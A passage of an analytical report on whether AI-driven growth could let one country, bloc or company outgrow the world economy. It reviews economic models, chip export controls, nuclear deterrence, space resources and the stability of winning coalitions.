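These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Every value of technology feedback from −0.30 to 0.50 was equally likely, which made feedback positive in about five of every eight runs. Of the 2,024 runs with a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had positive feedback. The gap therefore reached 100-fold in roughly 78% of the runs where AI progress reinforced itself, but in only about 5% of the others. The results depend mainly on whether the leader's AI improves itself faster than others can copy it.

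The top of the range for technology feedback also looks too high. Sytsma derives it from estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress, which imply that the technology gap widens by a steady 0.5 or so a year. But the model multiplies the existing gap by this number, so the gap grows faster each year. With a feedback of 0.25, this effect alone turns a twofold technology lead into a lead of about 4,600-fold in ten years. If the gap widened by a steady 0.25 a year instead, the lead would become 24-fold.

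Sytsma notes that the gap would stay finite, though perhaps very large, if catching up became easier as followers fell further behind, which is how it works in Lucas's formula.

The report also tests what a follower could achieve by intervening once the leader's income is five times its own. One package, "full-stack denial", slows the leader's research and its access to hardware. The other, "ecosystem containment", limits how widely third countries use the leader's AI. The table shows how often each one prevents a 100-fold gap that would otherwise occur within 20 years:

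| Intervention | Technology gap reinforces itself | Technology gap fades |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

If the follower acts earlier, strong denial prevents about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps even where technology reinforces itself, but this share drops quickly with delay. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the self-reinforcing runs better than the others. In the others, strong denial worked far better than weak denial, and it worked about as well across a range of early starting points. The figures in the last column are based on only about 80 runs. A follower can deny the leader hardware only if it controls something the leader needs.

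The model can't show whether trade limits a leader's growth. It has a single good, so the leader's export prices can't fall, and the blocs don't explicitly trade with each other. Sytsma lists this as a limitation and says trade could widen or narrow the gaps. For instance, if the leader sold AI-intensive products to the follower, both might gain, but the follower would have less reason to develop its own.

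### How AI's gains might spread between countries

Technology can spread slowly even when it isn't secret. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) emphasises that automation may not save money where wages are low. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who earns $65,000, but not one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who earns $2,000. Poor countries also have less reliable electricity and higher interest rates, which further discourage automation.

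In the article's model, machines take over a growing share of tasks everywhere, but later in poorer countries:

delay = time in which machine costs halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If the cost of machines halves every three years, a country where they are ten times as expensive relative to workers as in rich countries will automate about ten years later. The central scenario assumes this delay. In it, rich economies automate over 15 years and end up growing by 18% a year. After 25 years, average income in developing countries outside China is about a fifth of what it would be without the delay.

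The article leaves trade out of the model but discusses it as an objection. Fast growth in rich countries could increase demand for poor countries' exports. Coefficient Giving expects this to help mainly sellers of raw materials and tourism, because automated factories in rich countries would outcompete those in poor ones. That seems plausible if robots become cheap and capable, but poor countries would then also be able to afford them sooner.

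Most models with trade assume much weaker AI. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses an IMF model of the world economy and finds that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. The model scales each region's productivity gain by its exposure to AI, its preparedness and its access, according to RIETI, a Japanese research institute. Better preparation and access would narrow the difference in growth but probably not remove it.

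*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examines the role of trade more closely. SUERF's *Global Trade Linkages and the Cross-Country Distribution of the Gains from AI*, a summary by the same researchers, estimates that AI will add 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person over the next decade, depending on the country. Ten years at the top of this range instead of the bottom would make a country only about 9% richer. Countries slow to adopt AI gain from cheaper imports, but they can't stay competitive in the industries AI changes most unless they adopt it too.

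Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues at the World Trade Organization (2025) model AI as taking over some human tasks and lowering the cost of trade. Their four scenarios differ in the extent to which less-prepared economies catch up.

| Source | How AI spreads | Trade in goods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | After a fixed delay of ten years | Left out | Incomes in developing countries about a fifth of what they could be |
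| Cerutti and colleagues | According to exposure, preparedness and access | Included | Growth effect more than twice as large in advanced as in low-income economies |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Through adoption at home, with spillovers from abroad | Included | 0.1 to 0.95 points of extra growth a year |
| Bekkers and colleagues | Differently in each of four scenarios | Included | More trade and growth |
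| Sytsma | Gaps in technology fade or grow at a random rate | Left out | A 100-fold gap in about half of the runs |

All of these models largely assume the speed at which AI spreads. The models with trade show that cheap imports help countries that fall behind, but are a poor substitute for using AI at home. None of the models combines explosive growth, trade and an explanation of how fast other countries learn.

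### Holding technology back

A government that wants to keep its country's lead can restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines, or restrict foreign access to AI models. Davidson thinks the most likely way for a group of countries to outgrow the rest is for the United States and its allies to extend such controls against authoritarian countries.

Export controls might slow diffusion more than ordinary trade barriers do. In Buera and Oberfield's model, barriers keep out lesser goods and let the best ones through. A ban on the most advanced chips instead blocks the products a buyer could learn most from. It also limits the buyer's computing power, and better know-how can make up for only part of that.

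American controls on chip sales to China have so far made it harder for DeepSeek to keep up, but have not stopped it from learning the methods. After the controls began in October 2022, the chip designer Nvidia made slower versions of its chips that complied with the rules, until the US government banned those too a year later. DeepSeek used about 2,000 of the slower chips to train V3, the model R1 is based on. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

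American policy has also changed direction several times. In April 2025, the government effectively stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the stricter rules, but in July it agreed to allow them again. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

After four years of chip controls, the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones. It is unclear how much of this gap the controls caused, because Chinese companies were already behind before 2022. At a growth rate of 30% a year, a lead of months would add only a few percentage points to the United States' share of world output. Chip controls might matter more later, when a country's output depends on how many AI workers it can run as well as how good they are.

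The controls also encourage China to replace American chips, which matters more the longer the United States wants its lead to last. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Nvidia's former customers in China now have a strong reason to buy from Huawei and other Chinese makers, which can use the revenue to improve their products.

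Access to models is harder to control than access to chips. OpenAI blocked users in China from its programming interface in July 2024, and Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. But with only ordinary-looking accounts, a developer can collect a better model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called *distillation*. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

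An AI company could instruct its models not to help foreign customers copy American technology, but if several companies compete, a customer turned away by one can go to another. An AI company that sells to everyone might not even mind if a German customer copies another American firm's product. A single company that had both the best AI and the products worth copying would have a strong reason to refuse to help customers copy them.

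## Could a single company outgrow the world by selling to it?

If one company had the best AI and could keep customers from copying its products, it might pull ahead of every country, including its own. Forethought's article ends with this possibility, which Davidson considers unlikely but "surprisingly plausible".

A company would have to grow much more than a country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States would produce half of world output if it tripled its own output while everyone else's stayed the same. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, which is 2,400 times the revenue of a leading AI company if that company takes in $50 billion a year. On the same assumption about everyone else, the company would have to double its revenue more than eleven times to reach half of world output.

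Revenue also overstates what a company adds to world output, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. OpenAI, for example, has spent far more than it has earned, and much of that spending went to other companies for computing.

A country has its own farms, power plants and workers, but an AI company has to buy almost everything it uses. It also has to obey a government that can tax it, break it up or take it over.

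Huge companies are also hard to run because the head office can't know everything its local managers know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI could put local know-how into a form others can use and let decision-makers process far more information. Both changes could make it efficient to run much larger organisations from the centre.

### Can a small team outdo the economy it depends on?

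In 2008, Robin Hanson debated a more extreme idea with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected that an AI able to improve itself could leap far ahead of everything else, even if a small team had built it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange ("foom" is their word for the leap).

Hanson asked readers to imagine that a company called UberTool asked them to invest. UberTool has a set of tools that are unusually good at improving one another. It plans to sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries.

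The closest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team, which showed the public the first computer mouse in 1968, along with video conferencing and an early form of the web. The team used its own tools to build better ones and was years ahead of almost everyone, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who make and use the tools.

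Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far one competitor can pull ahead. If firms need inputs from each other, the winner's suppliers gain too, and if information leaks, others can copy the winner. Both conditions hold for a company that depends on trade.

Yudkowsky answered that AI projects are not much like trading economies. In a 2011 debate, he said that they mostly wrote their own code and used little of each other's work. He had also argued that technology could remove the need for suppliers. Someone who received a modern computer in 1950 could not take over the world with it, because making more computers takes an industry of chip factories. But a small factory that could make almost anything, including another factory, could make what its suppliers would otherwise provide.

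Events since then have mostly supported Hanson on how AI would develop. The leading models grew out of research that many groups published, and they run on chips that only a worldwide industry can make. Yudkowsky's point about supply chains is harder to dismiss, because nobody has yet built machines that can reproduce themselves without an outside economy. Most of the later arguments about companies depend on whether and how soon someone could build such machines.

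### Hoarding or selling

A company might not have to out-invent the rest of the world to stay ahead of it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, made this argument for a future in which many projects develop AI gradually. (A *decisive strategic advantage* is Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to permit complete world domination.)

In Kokotajlo's model, each project decides whether to publish its discoveries or keep them secret. Everyone can use what others publish, but only the discoverer can use a secret. The project with the most secrets therefore has the best technology, even if all the others together discover far more. Kokotajlo expected investors to support such a project for years. DeepMind, for example, was then losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it.

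Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, replied that companies let others use their technology because they get paid for it and can spend the money developing more. A company that refuses to sell will soon have less technology than competitors that sell. It also needs money to buy what other companies know, since they don't give away their best ideas either. Christiano thought selling makes a company grow faster as long as it isn't yet a large part of the world economy.

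Simple arithmetic shows why size matters here. If a trade makes the company and everyone else better off, it raises the company's share of world output whenever

company's part of the gains from the trade > company's share of world output

A company with 0.04% of world output passes this test with almost any sale, even if customers keep 99% of the gains. Once it produces half of world output, it has to keep more than half of the gains to pass. Anything competitors learn from the product counts as a gain for everyone else, so a sale that reveals an important secret can fail the test when the company is still much smaller.

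Hoarding technology can still work for a while. Suppose a secretive company raises $100 billion a year from investors, while a competitor that sells its technology starts with $25 billion a year for research and doubles that amount every year. The secretive company's total spending stays higher until sometime in the fifth year. If the competitor's budget doubles every six months instead, its total spending catches up early in the third year.

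Explosive growth therefore shortens the time in which hoarding can work. In the 2019 discussion, the writer Wei Dai similarly argued that if AI research sped up growth that much, the world would probably spend at least a tenth of its output on such research, and even Google couldn't keep up without earning money from its own. Kokotajlo accepted that investors who could afford the leading project one year might be far too poor the next. But he suggested that a government could tax the booming economy and spend the money on a secret project, whose budget would then grow with everyone else's.

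Wei Dai also pointed out that a company can sell a service without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies now do much the same, keeping their best models on computers they control while customers send requests and get answers. This largely removes the need to choose between secrecy and revenue, although customers can still train their own models on the answers.

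### Why a lead in ideas may not last

Kokotajlo later found that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time in his argument, a mistake none of the critics had noticed. He explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, written in January 2021.

For example, a company might have 300 secret ideas. If its competitors discover 100 ideas a year, they would need three years to find them all. If AI makes everyone ten times as productive, they would need less than four months. To keep its three-year lead, the company would need 3,000 secret ideas, which is hard if most of its progress comes from public discoveries that help its competitors just as much.

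A shorter lead can be worth as much as a longer one, because the company also grows faster. A lead of one year at a growth rate of 30% and a lead of about five weeks at 300% both make a company's output 35% larger than it would be with no lead. So a fixed stock of secrets keeps a company ahead only by a constant factor. A company that starts with a tiny fraction of world output would need far more than a factor of 1.35, or even ten, to outgrow the world.

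Kokotajlo still thought one company could gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the important research when AI progress took off. He also noted that Christiano had accepted this kind of outcome for major countries, but not for companies.

### Nine months to overtake everyone

Davidson's scenario in Forethought's article has two stages. First, one company gets a monopoly on frontier AI. It might do this by automating AI research before anyone else, then buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for rules that favour it, or sabotaging its competitors. It would then control nearly all of the world's mental labour, adjusted for quality.

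Christiano's doubts from 2019 apply to this first stage. If computing power is about to make someone rich enough to overtake the world, its owners should demand an enormous price for it. A company could get most of it cheaply only if the market had badly underpriced it. The company in Davidson's scenario could partly overcome this problem, because better algorithms let it do more with each chip and so pay more than its competitors can. But chip owners would still get much of the gain.

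In the second stage, the company has to own more physical capital, such as factories, machines and power plants, than the rest of the world combined. Everyone else has about $400 trillion of it, far too much to buy. The company therefore needs machines that build more machines, and has to finish before a competitor develops equally good AI. Davidson generously assumes that it starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months left. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with

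$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

The table shows how fast capital would have to double under other assumptions, if everyone else's stays at $400 trillion:

| Company's capital at the start | Doublings needed | Doubling time needed with a six-month lead | Doubling time needed with a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | 10.6 | 17 days | 2.3 months |
| $1 trillion | 8.6 | 3 weeks | 2.8 months |
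| $10 trillion | 5.3 | 5 weeks | 4.5 months |

Forty times as much money at the start only halves the number of doublings, so a longer lead helps more than a larger budget.

Davidson originally thought the company probably wouldn't outgrow the world, because he expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion would become only about $1.7 trillion in nine months, and the company would need 8.6 years to overtake everyone else.

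Assuming a constant doubling time may be too pessimistic, since the machines would probably improve as the company built more of them. A commenter on the article suggested that the growth rate might double with every three doublings of capital. The company would then meet Davidson's nine-month deadline with an initial doubling time of 2.4 months. With an initial doubling time of a year, it would still need about 3.7 years.

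Davidson later revised his view in the company's favour. He had counted the company's lead from when it first has AGI, but now thinks the count should start when AI software stops improving rapidly, because competitors can only catch up with its AI after that. By then the company would have much smarter AI than when it first reached AGI, and more time to experiment with robots.

The version Davidson finds most plausible has a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and robots that double every month at first. If that pace held, the company would have only $16 trillion of capital after six months. With the commenter's rate of improvement, it would pass $400 trillion in about four months. Davidson would still bet against the company, but less confidently than before.

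Even the successful version requires almost incredible construction. In the last month of Davidson's nine, the company would add $256 trillion of capital, more than the whole world now invests in eight years. No outside suppliers could deliver the materials for that, so the company's robots would have to run their own mines, power plants and chip factories. (The dollar figures use the prices at the start. Machines that can copy themselves within a month would soon become very cheap, so the company's share of world output at market prices could be much smaller than its share of the machines.)

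### Using sales to stop depending on sales

Kokotajlo no longer relies on hoarding alone. In his 2025 discussion with Davidson, he argued that a single company could follow the route he proposed for a leader, using sales of drugs, games and software to pay for a robot economy that eventually supplies itself. The company would keep its best AI for itself and sell only the second best, which would still be far better than anything its competitors offer.

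A company could not exceed half of world output through sales alone. If everyone else spends a fifth of their income on its products, and it makes nothing for its own use, its output is at most a fifth of theirs, or a sixth of the world total. It would reach half only if everyone else spent their entire income on its products. The company can grow beyond what sales allow only by making things for itself, above all more machines.

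But sales could pay for the start. The world spends very roughly $3 trillion a year on medicines, software and video games. A company that took over all three markets and could use all the revenue would have Davidson's $1 trillion in four months. Buying $400 trillion of capital with that revenue would take more than 130 years, even if prices didn't rise.

Kokotajlo thinks money would become almost worthless to the company once its robot economy was large enough. Christiano's argument for selling would then no longer apply, because the company could turn its own output directly into growth. Until then, the company would depend on customers and suppliers, who could demand a large share of the gains if they had other options.

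Kokotajlo and Davidson mainly disagree about how long that dependence would last. Kokotajlo puts the chance that superintelligent AI could develop something like self-copying nanobots within three months at between 5% and 50%. In his scenario, the AI would work out the theory first and then hire thousands of existing laboratories to run the experiments. Davidson agrees that the chance is above 5%, but thinks it is hard to know whether the doubling time of physical capital could fall below three months so soon.

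### What a government could do

Christiano suggested that a company with much better technology could take over the world just by selling products. Kokotajlo was sceptical because he expected such a company to attract too much attention and "get nationalized or taxed or copied".

Ordinary taxes might not slow such a company much. American companies can deduct the full cost of most new machines immediately, so one that reinvests everything may owe little tax on its profits. Robots that build more robots for their owner don't produce sales to tax either. A government could demand half of all the new machines. In Davidson's example, the company would then have $38 trillion of capital after nine months instead of $512 trillion. It would pass $400 trillion about six months later than without the tax, which might be long enough for a competitor to catch up.

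Antitrust law is probably too slow to break up the company in time. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, won in August 2024 and got a ruling on remedies in September 2025. American law also allows a monopoly won simply by making better products. Davidson expects the company to fight such cases in court while making the government dependent on its services.

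Competition authorities could do more at an earlier stage. They can review large mergers in advance, so they could stop the company from buying its competitors or essential suppliers. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, calls competition policy a critical tool for spreading the benefits of AI widely.

Nationalisation would be the fastest remedy. During the 2008 debate, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation "would fail to nationalize a for-profit firm under those circumstances", as Hanson and Yudkowsky record. Davidson also thinks a government would have strong national security reasons to intervene, because the company could use its factories to make weapons.

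A government still needs to notice the danger and have the legal power to act. President Truman seized most of the American steel industry in April 1952 to prevent a strike, but the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to. Congress could give a president that authority, though the company would lobby hard against it.

The government would have many chances to intervene before the company overtook everyone else. A company that grows from $1 trillion to $512 trillion by doubling its capital every month still has only $32 trillion four months before the end, less than a tenth of what everyone else has. Its mines, power plants and factories would be visible, and soldiers could occupy them. A company could probably complete the second stage only if its government supported it, failed to understand what was happening, or had already come under its influence.

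Nationalisation would stop the company, but the American government could let the machines keep multiplying. The United States would then have both the company's technology and a quarter of world output to start from, so it would be far better placed than the company to outgrow the rest of the world.

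## Would producing most of the world's output give control over it?

A country that produced 99% of the world's output would not automatically rule the people who produced the rest. It would have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage* only if its technology and other strengths were enough to dominate the world completely, even if it never used them to do so.

Forethought presents outgrowing the world as a way to get such an advantage peacefully, rather than by the obvious route of building an overwhelming military. The leader attacks nobody and breaks no international norm, so other countries have no clear moment to stop it. If it later wanted weapons, it would own nearly all the factories that could make them.

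### Economic size and nuclear weapons

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think that a country producing most of the world's output still couldn't control rivals that have nuclear weapons. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview published in March 2026, Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't dictate to Russia on anything its government cares about enough. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's output but have had little success coercing it.

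Before nuclear weapons, a country needed a large economy to defend itself, because wars depended on the size and quality of armies. A nuclear power needs only a *second-strike capability*, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to hit back with devastating force. The outcome of a dispute then depends less on which side is richer than on which side cares more and will run a higher risk of nuclear war. A government that fears conquest or overthrow usually cares more than one that wants a concession.

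Nuclear deterrence is a strong objection to "complete world domination", but one economy could still gain a great deal of control. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and some others rely on an ally's. Deterrence also works best for defending what a country already has. For example, a threat to destroy New York unless the United States shared its robot designs would hardly be credible. A nuclear power that had fallen to 0.1% of world output could probably keep its territory and its government, but it would have little influence over anything else.

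### Could the leader disarm its rivals?

Davidson agreed that his article should have dealt with nuclear deterrence. He replied that such a large economic lead would bring a large technological lead, which would probably allow the leader to eventually remove its rivals' ability to strike back. He called this part of the argument more speculative.

A leading country could try to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut them off from their commanders, or shoot down the missiles after launch. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will make any of these reliable. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may contain orders to retaliate if the government at home no longer exists. The United States is considering a missile shield that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20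 years and still stop only an arsenal the size of North Korea's. Nobody can rehearse the real attack, and rivals can respond cheaply, for example with decoys or netting over roads.

If a rival has 300 warheads and the leader has an independent 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all of them is about 5%, and on average three get through. A 95% chance of stopping them all would require a 99.98% chance of stopping each one. Many academics think that even a few surviving warheads would deter any attack, but American policy has long been based on the assumption that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

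*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that deterrence has lasted mainly because overcoming it costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. If an AI lead cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the leader's rival would spend ten times as much to build each missile as the leader spent to stop it.

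A larger economy helps the leader even if interceptors don't get cheaper. At the old prices, an economy 15 times as large as its rival could offset the rival's spending on missiles by spending a share of its output two thirds as large as the rival's. An economy 99 times as large as all others combined would need a share only a tenth as large as theirs. But by this measure the United States could already afford a full defence against Russia, so money can't be the only obstacle. Decoys and the need for near-perfect reliability also matter, and AI might help the side hiding its weapons too. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, expects AI to improve military deception, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

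The disagreement is largely about speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani assume that rivals can adapt as fast as new threats appear, and they concede that very rapid AI progress could change their conclusion. Davidson assumes a gap too wide for rivals to close. Kokotajlo suggested that if technology advanced 100 times as fast as normal, a six-month lead would be worth about 50 years of military progress.

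Both sides could be right about different stages. When the leader has 60% of world output, its rivals are still rich enough to build more missiles and submarines. When it has 99% and technology that they can't understand, their submarines seem unlikely to stay hidden forever. But a leader that takes 21 years to get there, as in the earlier example, gives its rivals many years of warning, which they could use to enlarge their arsenals, sabotage the leader's AI, or prepare to launch at the first sign of an attack. Pimpale expects such reactions as soon as governments believe deterrence might fail. These reactions would raise the risk of war even if deterrence never failed.

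### Taking resources in space

The leader's power might also fade once it ran out of new technology and the others caught up. Each country's output might then depend on its natural resources. The United States has about 6% of the world's land. If sunlight falling on its own land set the limit, its share of world output could eventually drop from 90% to about 6%.

Space could make the lead permanent. Forethought notes that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system while it was ahead, the others would never catch up, even if they copied all of its technology.

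Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take far more than 60% of these resources. Other countries would have strong reason to insist on their share if they expected to be dominated without it. The leading country might reassure them by promising to respect their sovereignty, if they believed the promise.

Today's space industry suggests that a country's share of space launches can be much larger than its share of world output. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, but one American company, SpaceX, launches nearly 80% of all payload, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026). In a podcast episode from Forethought (2026), Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discuss why SpaceX's new Starship rocket could raise the American share of launch capacity to around 99%. But other countries could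 build more rockets if they thought control of the solar system depended on it. Launches would also matter less once machines in space could build more machines from asteroids.

A head start might matter more. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes solar panels around the Sun that are built from asteroid material and power the mining for more panels. In its model, the panel area grows about 80-fold in four years, so a rival who started four years after a $500 million investment would have to invest $40 billion to catch up. Panels closer to the Sun can also shade a rival's panels.

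The table shows what a head start is worth to a country that invests 60% of the world total, if everyone's machines double at the same pace until they have used all the available resources:

| Head start, in doublings | Leader's share of space resources |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 6 | 99% |

At the pace in the solar-panel model, six doublings would take just under four years. In the discussion of that article, one commenter doubted that anyone would get even one year, because any country with self-copying machines would start using them at once. The commenter compared waiting a year to the United States choosing not to grow for a century. Davidson questioned whether space adds much, because one country may have enough room to grow on Earth to become dominant before it expands into space.

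The leader might also use force to keep others out. Its rivals could then jam or hack its satellites or attack its launch sites. A nuclear power might treat access to space as a vital interest if losing it would leave that country permanently at the leader's mercy. So a country with 60% of output could take nearly everything in space if its rivals were several doublings behind or unable to resist, but probably not otherwise.

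The law would not settle who controls resources in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory there, but The Space Review reports that countries disagree about how the treaty's principles apply to mining. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed their own space mining laws.

Countries could make the race less tempting by dividing resources in stages. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* discusses a proposal to hand out 10% of space resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. A lead on any one date would then be worth much less, if the leading countries kept to the agreement.

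### Would a winning bloc split again?

A bloc that outgrew everyone else would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. In a winning bloc of 51 equal parties, 26 could later outgrow the other 25. Then 14 of the 26 could do the same, then 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. A party that joins the original 51 without knowing who will be dropped has about a 4% chance of being one of the last two.

Forethought gives four reasons why this might not stop a bloc from forming.

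*The members might take the risk.* People join coups even though a successful coup makes the next one more likely. The gamble can also leave members better off on average. For example, four equal parties each start with a quarter of the total. If three of them outgrow the fourth, and two of those three then outgrow the other, each of the original three has a two-in-three chance of ending up with half. Their average share is then a third, which is more than the quarter they started with.

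*They might share an ideology.* The members would have to trust that no smaller group among them will later unite around a cause that excludes the rest. In both the French and Russian revolutions, people who shared an ideology still purged one another.

*They might make binding commitments.* AI could help, for instance if all members relied on systems that refused to assist a breakaway group. Each member would need a way to check that nobody had secretly changed those systems or built others.

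*The leader might be a single country.* Its government could stop half the economy from leaving the other half behind. This is probably the best of the four answers, but it assumes that the government is accountable to the whole country. A commenter on Forethought's article asked what would keep the owners of AI loyal to everyone else once the owners no longer needed them.

Cautious members could also protect themselves by forming a larger bloc. Suppose nobody will join a group that would later drop them. Two equal parties are stable because neither can outgrow the other. Three are unstable because two can outgrow the third. Four are stable because it takes three to outgrow the fourth, and two of those three would then drop the other, who therefore refuses to take part. By the same reasoning, groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 are stable, and groups of sizes in between are not. Among 100 equal parties,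 64 could therefore outgrow the other 36 and stay together. Real countries differ in size and can't predict one another this well, but the example shows that foresight alone needn't prevent a winning bloc.

Physical limits make repeated splits unlikely on Earth. Under Davidson's formula, a bloc of 51 needs to grow 2,400-fold. For 26 of its members to then outgrow the other 25, they would have to grow about 2,450-fold again, or nearly six million-fold in total. If their energy use grew in proportion, they would need well over a hundred times as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight.

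### Who would choose to cut trade?

Competing companies spread their country's technology by selling it abroad, so a government that wanted its economy to outgrow the rest of the world would have to stop those sales. Forethought thinks this would conflict with American values as well as business interests, because it would mean excluding friendly democracies to dominate them.

A small group that seized power might have fewer scruples. If obedient AI systems ran the government and much of the economy, the group wouldn't need the cooperation of officials, managers or workers, and could block any sales it wanted to. But it would then be misleading to say that the country had outgrown the world, because most of its citizens might have no more control over the AI systems than foreigners did.

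*How to make the future better* warns that even a democracy could become autocratic once its economy and army no longer need human labour, so it argues against letting any single country become dominant. It suggests developing AGI in a multilateral project, or giving democracies other than the United States a larger role in making chips. The second idea would help those countries only while the leading country couldn't replace what they supplied.

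A bloc of allies wouldn't need a coup. Its members could keep trading with one another and restrict only what they sold to rivals. The estimates of decoupling suggest this would cost much less than cutting off everyone, and governments could defend it to voters on national security grounds. This makes a bloc the more realistic way to outgrow rivals, though its members would have to agree on what to restrict, and companies that sell to rivals would object.

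### What governments and companies want

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI action plan "Winning the AI Race". According to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), the plan promises overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages to whichever country dominates AI. But it also promotes exports of American AI technology, which a government that wanted to outgrow the whole world would have to limit. The plan therefore looks more like a bid for influence and market share.

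China published its own plan for global AI governance days later. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that China is behind in the most important areas and would gain by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. The institute also criticises both governments for treating AI like a class of weapons they could count and cap, when it is a general-purpose technology.

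*2028* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, urges the United States and its allies to secure a lasting lead of 12 to 24 months over China by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic says it wants democracies to set the rules for AI, and it expects safety talks with China to go better if the United States is far ahead. It expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line.

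A lead of 12 to 24 months would probably not be enough to outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose the United States and its allies start with 60% of world output and grow at 30% a year, while everyone else grows at 3% until they catch up technologically, with both rates compounded continuously. The lead would raise the bloc's share to between 66% and 72%. If the bloc's output doubled every year instead, its share would reach 74% to 85%.

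Others see less need for a lead. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues that Chinese dominance in AI would not threaten the existence of the United States, because nuclear weapons protect it, and expects the world to have several centres of power. This applies Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument to the country that might fall behind, and it depends just as much on deterrence continuing to work.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wants the two governments to slow down together. Its *AI 2040* recommends that they delay superintelligence until 2040, ten years later than it would otherwise arrive in the scenario. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared fear of AI doesn't settle who keeps the lead, who inspects whom, or who gets the gains after a slowdown.

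As Friedman points out, the hardest part of any such agreement is that a delay gives the country that is behind time to catch up, so the leader gives up more. But the leader may still prefer a secure share to the risk of war, accidents or losing the race. Forethought's podcast episode raises the possibility that the American lead in launch capacity could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China, even without a space race.

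### Does trade keep the peace?

According to an old argument, countries should want to depend on each other, because war would then deprive both of trade. On this view, a leading economy that cuts off trade with its rivals removes one of their reasons not to attack. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes a related calculation for a country that is behind in AI. If AI brings gradual gains, the country loses more by fighting than by falling somewhat behind. But if AI is about to give its rival a decisive advantage, the country may think it has to strike before it is too late.

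The historical evidence for peace through trade is mixed. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers when they went to war in 1914. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that dependence on trade prevents war only while governments expect the trade to continue. Japan got about 80% of its oil from the United States until the Americans cut off supplies in the summer of 1941, and it attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

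Dependence would also become one-sided as a leader outgrew the others. The frictionless Armington example with σ = 6 gives these losses of real income if all trade stops:

| Leader's share of world output | Leader's loss | Loss for the rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24% | 6% |
| 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 90% | 2% | 37% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 60% |

Trade would therefore restrain the leader less and less, while other countries would have more and more to lose if it stopped. A leader with 99% of world output could threaten to stop trading and lose almost nothing by doing so. That threat might give it more control over countries without nuclear weapons than an army would. North Korea's survival under sanctions suggests that a determined government can resist even this kind of pressure, but North Koreans have suffered terribly as a result.

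Mutual dependence would discourage war most while the leader's economy and the rest of the world's were of similar size. The leader might also first consider decoupling at that stage, when it produced just over half of world output. If it decoupled gradually to protect its own growth, its rivals would have years to conclude that trade was ending, and would still be strong enough to fight.
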